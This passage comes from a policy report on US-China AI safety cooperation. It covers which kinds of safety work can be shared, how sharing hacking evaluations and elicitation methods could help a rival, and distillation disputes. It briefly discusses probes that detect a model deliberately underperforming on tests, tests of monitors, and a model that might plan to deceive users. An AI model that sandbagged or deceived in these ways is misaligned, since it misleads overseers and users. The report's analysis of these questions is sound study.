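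Capability may also have worse effects in agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes that several provide preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. This finding is more directly relevant to the separation proposal than the correlations are, because it concerns the effect of safety work itself.

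### A method that is 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable

Many useful methods will probably improve both safety and capability. Sheehan gives the example of a method that would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable" and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

A simple calculation shows when that would reduce harm. Suppose the method cuts the chance of a serious failure by a quarter, and the harm from each failure grows with capability raised to some power *e*. The method then multiplies total expected harm by:

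0.75 × 1.02^*e*

If harm grows in proportion to capability, *e* is 1 and total harm falls by 23.5 percent. If *e* is 5, harm still falls by about 17 percent. Harm rises only if *e* exceeds about 14.5, since 0.75 × 1.02^14.5 is about 1. With *e* that high, doubling a model's capability would make each failure more than 20,000 times as harmful. On these assumptions, the safety gain in Sheehan's example easily outweighs the capability gain, but the example is hypothetical.

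The calculation's main omission is the strategic harm from a stronger rival, which the United States would suffer even if Chinese models never failed. Suppose Americans expected $100 billion of damage from failures of Chinese models. With *e* at 1, sharing the method would save them $23.5 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the strategic harm from a 2 percent gain in Chinese capability were less than that. Nobody can estimate either figure with much confidence. Someone who fears Chinese military power more than accidents with Chinese models could accept all of Sheehan's numbers and still refuse to share the method.

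The calculation also assumes that people won't use a model more when it becomes safer, although RAND expects that they will. If *e* is 1, a 31 percent increase in use would cancel the whole reduction in harm, even if the new tasks were no more dangerous than the old ones.

Small gains in capability can also add up. If the two countries shared twenty such methods and the gains compounded, the rival's models would become about 49 percent more capable. The failure rate would also fall, though the size of the drop would depend on whether the methods prevented different failures or the same ones. A government would therefore need to consider the whole exchange as well as each method.

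Finally, "25 percent safer" has no single meaning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzes nine benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' study whose scores did not closely track capability. Apart from the jailbreak tests, most were only weakly correlated with one another. A method might therefore stop a quarter of jailbreaks and do nothing about dishonesty. An average capability gain of 2 percent could likewise hide a large gain in a dangerous skill such as finding software flaws.

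### Which kinds of safety work separate well

Training on preferences is hard to separate from capability work, whether people or AI judges provide the ratings, because the ratings reward usefulness as well as safety. The same is true of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models that outperform their human supervisors. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term for ways of making models better at mathematics. General work on accuracy and reliability is also hard to separate, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful for almost any purpose.

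Interpretability is harder to classify. Broad research into how models work could inspire more efficient designs, although few such ideas seem to have lasted. Narrower research carries less risk. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has tested probes, small programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity when it is deliberately underperforming on a test. These probes don't teach the model any new skills. They worked well on small models but were less accurate when a larger model performed a complex task with outside tools, so both countries could benefit from improving them.

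Methods that restrict or monitor a model are the easiest to separate from capabilities research. They include filters that block dangerous answers, training against power-seeking, and ways of removing dangerous knowledge. Work on honesty under pressure also looks promising, because models have not become more honest just by getting bigger. For most of these methods, however, the evidence is that making a model more capable does not make it safer in these ways. There is much less direct evidence that the methods leave capability unchanged.

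Laboratories could fill that gap by testing each method on a fixed model before sharing it. Labeling a method as safety work can't replace this test. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat research as safety work simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

Some methods that improve safety without making models much more capable would still do little for China's mostly open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Removing harmful material from the training data may last longer, because the model never learns the dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can leave harmless abilities intact, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

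## What an exchange of evaluations gives away

Most proposals for American and Chinese cooperation on AI safety include evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues judged them harder to share than protocols or verification. Sharing evaluations can be dangerous, even though a test only measures a model, because developers can train models on test tasks, the methods that bring out a model's best performance also make it more useful, and some tests contain secrets.

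### Tests as training material

A good evaluation supplies the tasks and the automatic check for success that a developer needs to train a model by trial and error.

Many tests of a model's hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for practice. Each challenge hides a short string of text, called the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a computer system. If the model reports the correct flag, the testing software records a success, so no human has to judge the attempt.

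In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers assembled 658 capture-the-flag hacking challenges from public material. They kept 486 runs in which an AI agent had found the flag and trained Qwen3, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate those runs. The training raised scores on established hacking tests by up to 11.6 percentage points, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026).

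An attacker may need very little computing power to improve a hacking agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours of computing on one advanced chip to raise an agent's score on a public hacking test by more than 40 percent. An agent that had solved 40 of 100 challenges would then solve at least 56. They argue that hacking agents are easy to improve this way because the attacker can reliably check whether each attempt worked.

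Developers of ordinary AI products also treat tests and training tasks as nearly interchangeable. NVIDIA's technical documentation page *Benchmarks* describes a benchmark as a fixed set of rules for comparing models, applied to tasks and an answer checker that developers can also use for training. Such material is valuable. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

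A Chinese laboratory could benefit from an American test even without training on it. Bucknall and colleagues note that a numerical test of a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a measure of progress. For example, an engineer could test several versions of a model and keep the one that scored highest at hacking.

Chinese laboratories may still gain little from any particular American test. They can already use the public challenges that these researchers used, so a private test would help them mainly if it covered skills that the public ones miss, such as long attacks across a whole network. Training on flags may also teach a model shortcuts that would fail in a real attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that developers check whether a run produced the flag, not how it did so.

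Sharing a test can also make it useless for evaluating safety. Once a laboratory has trained a model on the test's tasks, the model may score well only because it has memorized them. Both countries would then need a new test.

### How much elicitation adds

Elicitation methods are often more sensitive than test questions, because a developer can use them to improve a model immediately. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such methods were worth. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement:

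compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, and *C*′ is what an equally good model would have needed without the method. A gain of 5 means the method raised the test score as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests, though it made the model about ten times as expensive to run. Generating 100 answers and using a second model to choose the best had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the running cost. When a method needed extra training, that training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results and were not highly confident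 in any single estimate. The gains also often applied to only one kind of task.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Bucknall and colleagues observe that some reasoning models already have the step-by-step instruction built in, so an American laboratory would reveal nothing new by explaining it.

Later studies still found that the set-up had a large effect on results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of a set of real software problems with a simple set-up and 62.2 percent with the best public one. The best set-ups typically gave a model more tools or computing power, and many used knowledge of the test, with separate prompts for finding a bug, writing a check for it and trying again.

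Elicitation can change which model looks stronger. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated office work. Without additional instructions, GPT-5.4 completed 30 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's own agent software, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17 percent in Anthropic's. In a different agent program, with detailed instructions, GPT-5.4 completed 53 percent and Opus 63 percent. The instructions on how to use the tools also made unsafe actions more common, but a separate general prompt counteracted that increase and raised the success rate.

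The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how model performance changes with a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models given 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. The effect depends on the subject, since models answering health questions stopped improving within their usual budget.

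Any laboratory can pay for a bigger budget, which is hardly a secret method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also used deliberately simple techniques. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, public software replaced the older part with a summary, and the agent could keep submitting new answers. A Chinese laboratory could copy all of this today. An American laboratory has to protect only the smaller set of prompts, tools and training methods that it has developed privately.

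### Secrets in the questions

A test can also reveal sensitive information unrelated to AI. To test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, experts have to write questions about weapon design. If they know classified work, they will naturally ask about the steps they know to be difficult. A foreign reader might learn which steps those are from the questions alone, and would learn much more from the answers.

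Biological tests raise the same problem. A hacking test can also contain secrets, such as a flaw in widely used software that nobody has fixed yet.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, their methods, the model version and the uncertainty in the results, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), these details include data from chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking tests, and what evaluators have learned about getting around a model's safeguards.

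The two countries could also choose less dangerous subjects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest tests of whether a model produces false or biased content and joint work on testing models in several languages, where each country has expertise the other lacks. They also think rivals could safely cooperate on testing the programs that monitor AI systems. Such a test measures how well a monitor catches misbehaviour, so a laboratory that trained on it would mostly get a better monitor.

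### A hacking test, layer by layer

Suppose American and Chinese laboratories want to know whether a model could break into a company's computer network without human help. They design a test with 200 simulated networks and agree to call a model dangerous if it breaks into at least 20 percent of them. Sharing this evaluation isn't a single decision, because it has several layers:

| Layer | What a rival gains | What safety loses if it stays secret |
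|---|---|---|
| Risk category and threshold | Little beyond knowing what the other country fears | One country may release a model that the other would call dangerous |
| Scoring rule | A yardstick, but one of little use without tasks | Nobody can compare the two countries' scores |
| Sample tasks | The style and difficulty of the test, and a few training examples | A laboratory may build an easier test and wrongly conclude that its model is safe |
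| Full task set | A ready-made training environment and a way to track progress | Nobody abroad can repeat the test exactly |
| Elicitation set-up | Methods that may improve its own models at once | A laboratory may underestimate what its own model can do |
| Results | Evidence of how strong the other country's models are and where they fail | Each country gets less warning of what coming models will be able to do |
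| Access to the model | A chance to use the model, learn from its answers or look for ways to steal it | Outsiders must take the developer's word for the results |

The United States and China can easily share an evaluation's category, threshold and scoring rule, because these contain no attack methods. If they don't share these, the two countries might call quite different models "dangerous".

An American laboratory could limit its sample tasks to old ones that its best models already solve. There are more and more of these. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking test suites. But a task that is too easy for the strongest American model could still help train a weaker Chinese one, so the laboratory should share only a few.

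Keeping the laboratories' full task sets private would probably reduce safety only modestly. Chinese engineers could build 200 networks of their own from the scoring rule and some samples. Each country could then check whether its models were near the threshold, although the two tests would not be identical.

Withholding the elicitation set-up could do more harm. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. In the example above, a Chinese laboratory using the smaller budget would see its model break into 10 of the 200 networks and conclude that the model was safe. With the larger budget, the model would break into 60, well above the threshold of 40. Criminals who later downloaded the model could choose the larger budget.

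A laboratory could plausibly underestimate models by testing them with too few tokens. No model that UK AISI tested could complete a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped its test at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

The American laboratory could prevent this error without sharing its best prompts. It would only need to say how many tokens and attempts it allows for each task, and advise testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. UK AISI has already published similar advice, and Chinese laboratories could afford to follow it, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. The laboratories might still underestimate a model if private prompts or tools made a large difference, so they could set a lower threshold, such as 10 percent.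 Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar safety buffer against later improvements in elicitation.

Some results are also public, including UK AISI's estimates of how well the leading American models hack, which anyone in China can read. An American laboratory would reveal more by sharing results for an unreleased model, or the full record of a model's attacks, which could be used to train other models. It could instead report only whether the model had passed the threshold. That would alert China that such models now exist without showing how they work.

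*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American AI safety institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from allied institutes, share others, and decide on the rest case by case. The United States would presumably share less with China.

### Testing without handing over the test or the model

The last layer, access to the model, causes the most difficulty. If Chinese testers had an American model's weights, they could test it thoroughly, but they would also have the model. Testers can evaluate a model in several ways without receiving its weights, though each has a weakness.

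Under supervised access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and watches what the testers do. Giving testers more access means they can measure the model's abilities more accurately, but it also gives them more opportunity to work out how the model was built, tamper with it or steal its weights.

Supervised access protects the developer's model better than it protects the tester's tasks. When American testers send their tasks to a Chinese laboratory's computers, the laboratory can record them and use them for training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the developer and the tester need privacy, and that current methods protect the tester particularly poorly.

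Secure computing could in principle protect both the model and the test tasks. The developer would encrypt the model, and the testers would encrypt their tasks. A specially protected processor would decrypt both only inside itself, run the test, and release only the score. Before sending anything, each side could check a digital proof of which program the processor was running. Bucknall and colleagues say that early demonstrations suggest a secure environment can keep test data private.

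Such a system would be hard to use for a test between the United States and China. Each country would have to trust the processor, and a hidden flaw in it could expose both the weights and the tasks. The simulated networks would also have to run inside the protected system. The testers would need a way to confirm that the developer had submitted the model it meant to release, not a weaker version.

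A score alone can also mislead. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two models ran into software faults on 13 to 40 percent of the hacking tasks they failed. The testers could investigate these faults because they had records of what the models did. With only a score, they might have mistaken a broken test for a weak model. A protected system would therefore have to release some information about failures, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on what that information could include.

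Sharing software is much simpler. American and Chinese laboratories could each use *Inspect*, UK AISI's free program for running evaluations, to test their own models at home on private tasks. Their results would be recorded in the same way and so be easier to compare. Bucknall and colleagues think general software like this is unlikely to expose sensitive information or help a rival in the way that elicitation methods might.

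*Inspect* contains some elicitation, because it supplies the automatic summaries that let an agent keep working on long tasks. But UK AISI has made it public, so an exchange would give China nothing it can't already download. With this approach, however, neither country could be sure the other had reported its results honestly.

### What joint tests have achieved

The best evidence on how countries can test models together comes from a network of government AI institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025 the members agreed to focus on measurement and evaluation, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports, and dropped "safety" from the network's name.

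The network ran its first joint test in November 2024, using *Inspect* and a similar program from Singapore. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest at the time and the first to focus on agents. UK AISI's list of participants includes every member except the United States. One group used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese, to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in at most about 57 percent of cases in any language, and the other in at most about 35 percent. The best results in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation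 had reached about 99 percent, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The participants also learned that they could not leave the scoring to AI. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases, and another in about 28 percent. For most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the humans.

A second group, from the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union, tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models on public challenges. They first used identical settings, then varied the number of attempts, the tools, the prompts and the token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's 2026 findings on newer models were very different, so testers can't assume that a budget chosen for one generation of models will suit the next.

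These exercises mainly improved methods. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents well, and they cautioned that their samples were small. By July 2026 the network had completed its first guide to good practice, which includes advice on elicitation, one of the most sensitive parts of an evaluation.

The third exercise also exposed few secrets, because the participants used public tests and the hacking group used models that anyone could download. American and Chinese institutes could likewise run the same public challenges on the same open-weight model, compare their scores and work out why they differed. Neither would have to show the other a private test or an unreleased model. They would learn whether they measured danger in the same way, but little about either country's strongest private models.

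As of the start of December 2026, neither government has announced any joint test. The Straits Times reported that, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices. AsiaOne's account of his interview after the summit does not mention joint testing.

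## How much of a model can be copied from its weights or its answers

Foreign testers who can only question a model don't receive its weights, but they do get its answers, and a developer can train another model on those. This kind of distillation could copy some of an American model's abilities even while the weights stayed on the laboratory's own computers. How much could be copied depends mainly on what users can see, how many answers they collect and what their own model can already do.

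### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used distillation at Google to compress large networks into small ones that cost less to run (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015).

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs into three categories. For a picture of a BMW, it produces a raw score of 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". It converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

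*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw score for category *i*, *q*ᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all categories. *T* is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. When *T* is 1, the teacher gives "BMW" a probability of 99.7 percent, "garbage truck" about 0.2 percent and "carrot" almost nothing. When *T* is 5, the probabilities are 70, 21 and 9 percent.

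The student learns from the teacher's probabilities that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, whereas an ordinary label would only identify the picture as a BMW. A higher temperature makes the small probabilities of wrong answers large enough to influence training.

Training then adjusts the student to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = *a* × *T*² × *H*(*p*, *q*) + (1 − *a*) × *H*(*y*, *q*₁)

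*H* is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from a target. *H*(*p*, *q*) compares the student's probabilities *q* with the teacher's probabilities *p*, both at the same high temperature. *H*(*y*, *q*₁) compares the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1 with the correct label *y*. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct labels counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities. A high temperature weakens the teacher's influence on training in proportion to 1/*T*², so they multiplied *H*(*p*, *q*) by *T*² to restore it.

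One test of this used pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which closed about 91 percent of the gap. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network had no protection against memorising its training pictures when it learned from labels alone.

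In another experiment, they removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for pictures of other digits. Recognising digits is far simpler than processing language, but the result suggests that a developer can't always protect a skill by withholding examples of it.

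### What each kind of access reveals

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more, and then picks one. The answer shows only the tokens that were picked, so a student model trained on the text can't learn directly from the probabilities the teacher model gave the alternatives. Some of those probabilities could be estimated by asking the same question repeatedly, but it would take about a million answers to find an alternative with a probability of one in a million.

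Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Hinton's method isn't possible through the interfaces American companies sell, because they don't expose the information it needs. Distillation now usually means training on text that a stronger model wrote. Some interfaces show more than text, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) recommends describing any threat by what the interface shows, how many questions the rival can ask and how much data it can collect.

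| What a rival has | What its student can learn from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every probability and internal value | The computing power to run and train the models |
| An interface that shows some probabilities | The likeliest alternatives at each step | The developer decides how many to show |
| Answers with the reasoning behind them | Complete worked solutions | The student sees only the tokens the teacher picked |
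| Answers alone | Finished text, code and results | On hard problems there are no steps to imitate |

A rival with the weights may not need a student, since it can train the original model further. It might still want one if the original is too expensive to run. But models from different companies often split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes two ways around this: translating between the two sets of tokens, or training the student to match the original model's internal values instead of its outputs. The second method requires the weights or unusually generous access to the model.

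Withholding a model's weights blocks the fullest forms of copying, but people can still distil any useful model to some extent by questioning it. A rule against giving China "distillable" models would therefore be hard to apply if it covered only weights. It would also have to cover who may question the model, how often, and whether they see its reasoning. The next section considers whether American law can treat such access as an export.

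### How well students learn from text

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on learning from a model's text. DeepSeek's engineers used their reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 samples, then trained smaller open-weight models to imitate them. The engineers could have used R1's probabilities too, but they used only text, so the experiment gives some idea of what an outsider could achieve with the same answers and reasoning.

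They compared one of these students with a model trained without a teacher. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. The second model learned by trial and error, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
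| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that distillation was also much cheaper. But the distilled model scored lower on AIME than its teacher, R1, which scored 79.8 percent. A larger distilled model, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than the smaller one on AIME, scoring 70.0 percent.

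Distillation also transferred some abilities much better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o scored 9.3, but GPT-4o was well ahead on graduate-level science and programming. Judging the student by its mathematics scores alone would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

DeepSeek also raised its large base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning alone, but the same approach failed on its smaller models. A Chinese company with a strong base model and plenty of computing power can develop on its own much of what a weaker company would have to copy. DeepSeek added that progress beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

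A model trained on another model's output learns more from the reasoning than from the final answers, at least when it is small. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. It solved 3.4 percent of the test problems after training on final answers alone, compared with 52 to 55 percent after training on reasoning from commercial Gemini, Claude or GPT models. A worked solution shows a weak model which steps to take, while an answer of "18" gives it almost no help with the next problem.

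Bare answers could be more useful to a stronger laboratory. If its model can already reason, the laboratory can have it attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. Results from a model with 3 billion parameters don't show how much this would help developers of models hundreds of times larger.

### What sixteen million exchanges could teach

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic traced the accounts through technical records, in some cases to named researchers, and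 said it had high confidence in the attributions.

Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion, which would still be at most about 2.7 percent of such a set.

But Claude's answers are useful to the Chinese laboratories mainly in post-training, which takes far less data than pretraining. Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model general knowledge and a command of language, and post-training teaches it to carry out particular kinds of work. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo 3, says that model was fine-tuned on a set of examples containing 20 billion tokens. Even the low estimate for the Claude exchanges is nearly that large. There were 16 million exchanges, 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek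 used to train its distilled models.

Counting tokens can also understate the value of an exchange. Some of DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but a developer can use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, laboratories also used Claude to write new tasks for their own models to practise on. Evaluation tasks are useful for training too.

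Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, but that the other two laboratories collected enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. Using the data well is also a research problem, because text from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student worse, and the strongest model available is often not the best teacher for a given student.

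In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. It works best at the start of post-training, when a developer may need about a million good examples, and when a developer begins training a model in a subject where American laboratories are far ahead, such as advanced physics. After that, developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, though another company's model can grade them.

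Distillation also saves a laboratory computing power. Generating good training examples takes many chips, and a company that can't buy the chips can pay for another company's answers instead. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories have probably become good at this because American export controls limit their supply of chips. Anthropic supports those controls, arguing that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both ordinary training and copying.

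Both have a stake in the matter, since Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accused and has long supported export controls, and Lambert builds open models and wants to protect open research. Anthropic's count is probably the more reliable part of its report, because the company has records of its own traffic. Anthropic did not measure how much the exchanges improved any Chinese model. That would require training one version of a model with Claude's answers and one without, which only the Chinese laboratories could easily do.

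### The American government's accusations

In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. But he conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. They could perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

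This concession fits DeepSeek's experiment, in which student models did well on some tests and poorly on others. It also weakens the comparison between distillation and stealing a model's weights, because a thief would get all of the model's abilities. But a partial copy may be enough for a rival, such as a Chinese company that wants to sell a coding assistant and doesn't need Claude's knowledge of poetry.

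The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. A Fudan University commentary interpreted the memorandum as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, aligned with American interests.

The most disputed case concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that on 22 July the White House alleged Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to create it. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had done this. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

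Timing is the best argument against the charge. China's Ministry of Commerce pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the releases of Chinese and American models. Lambert independently concluded that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3, although it could help later models. Moonshot could still have used older American models.

Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out that K3 learned from Claude, even if K3 has a new architecture. Architecture determines how a model processes information, and training data determines what it learns, so a company could improve both at once.

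In January, users noticed that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert explains that a student model picks up such habits when it learns to predict a teacher model's text. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the internet also contains a lot of text that Claude wrote for other people.

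The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the strongest accusations in an advisory issued on 8 September. They claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

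The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for cheap training, arguing that its widely cited figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

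The agencies' details make it more credible that large-scale distillation took place, but they are much weaker evidence that it was the core of anyone's strategy. Chinese developers still have to pretrain their models, and DeepSeek has shown it can produce strong reasoning with reinforcement learning and no teacher model. An analysis in Just Security argues for government action to keep extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, but how much ability the campaigns transferred remains uncertain.

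Some evidence emerged in November that making distillation harder had slowed Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a delay that a person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better American safeguards. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. By then Anthropic had raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

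The reports relied on anonymous sources. If the reports are right, distillation was saving these companies time, but they don't show that the companies needed it. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, the same month, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. New American limits on overseas computing power threatened to delay GLM-5.5 further.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that blocking distillation will have an earlier effect than limiting computing power, by slowing the post-training behind intermediate releases. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

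The effect will also vary by company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories resort to distillation because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. But the American agencies accused Alibaba too, so companies with plenty of data may still distill.

The Commerce Ministry has countered that American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. The example suggests that distillation is an ordinary technique in both countries, but it doesn't refute the charge that Chinese companies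 broke the terms of use.

Distillation could also undermine the purpose of the separation proposal, which is to share safety work while withholding capabilities. Anthropic warns that student models are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, adds that a student may learn strong coding skills but little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. Chinese laboratories would then receive American capabilities without American safety work.

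### Defences and their cost to researchers

The leading American companies no longer show users their models' full reasoning. Most replace it with a summary, so that a rival can't collect complete worked solutions. But Allouah and colleagues found that even commercial models' summaries transferred substantial ability to the small mathematics student model in their experiment.

Honest users also lose information when a model's full reasoning is withheld. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that full reasoning helps people follow and verify a model's work. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a summary can obscure important steps or introduce mistakes.

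The loss is worse for safety researchers. Suppose a model gives a user false financial advice, and an outside researcher wants to know whether it made a mistake or meant to mislead. The full reasoning might contain an arithmetic error or a plan to deceive the user, but a summary might leave out either one. The researcher would have to ask the developer for special access to the full reasoning.

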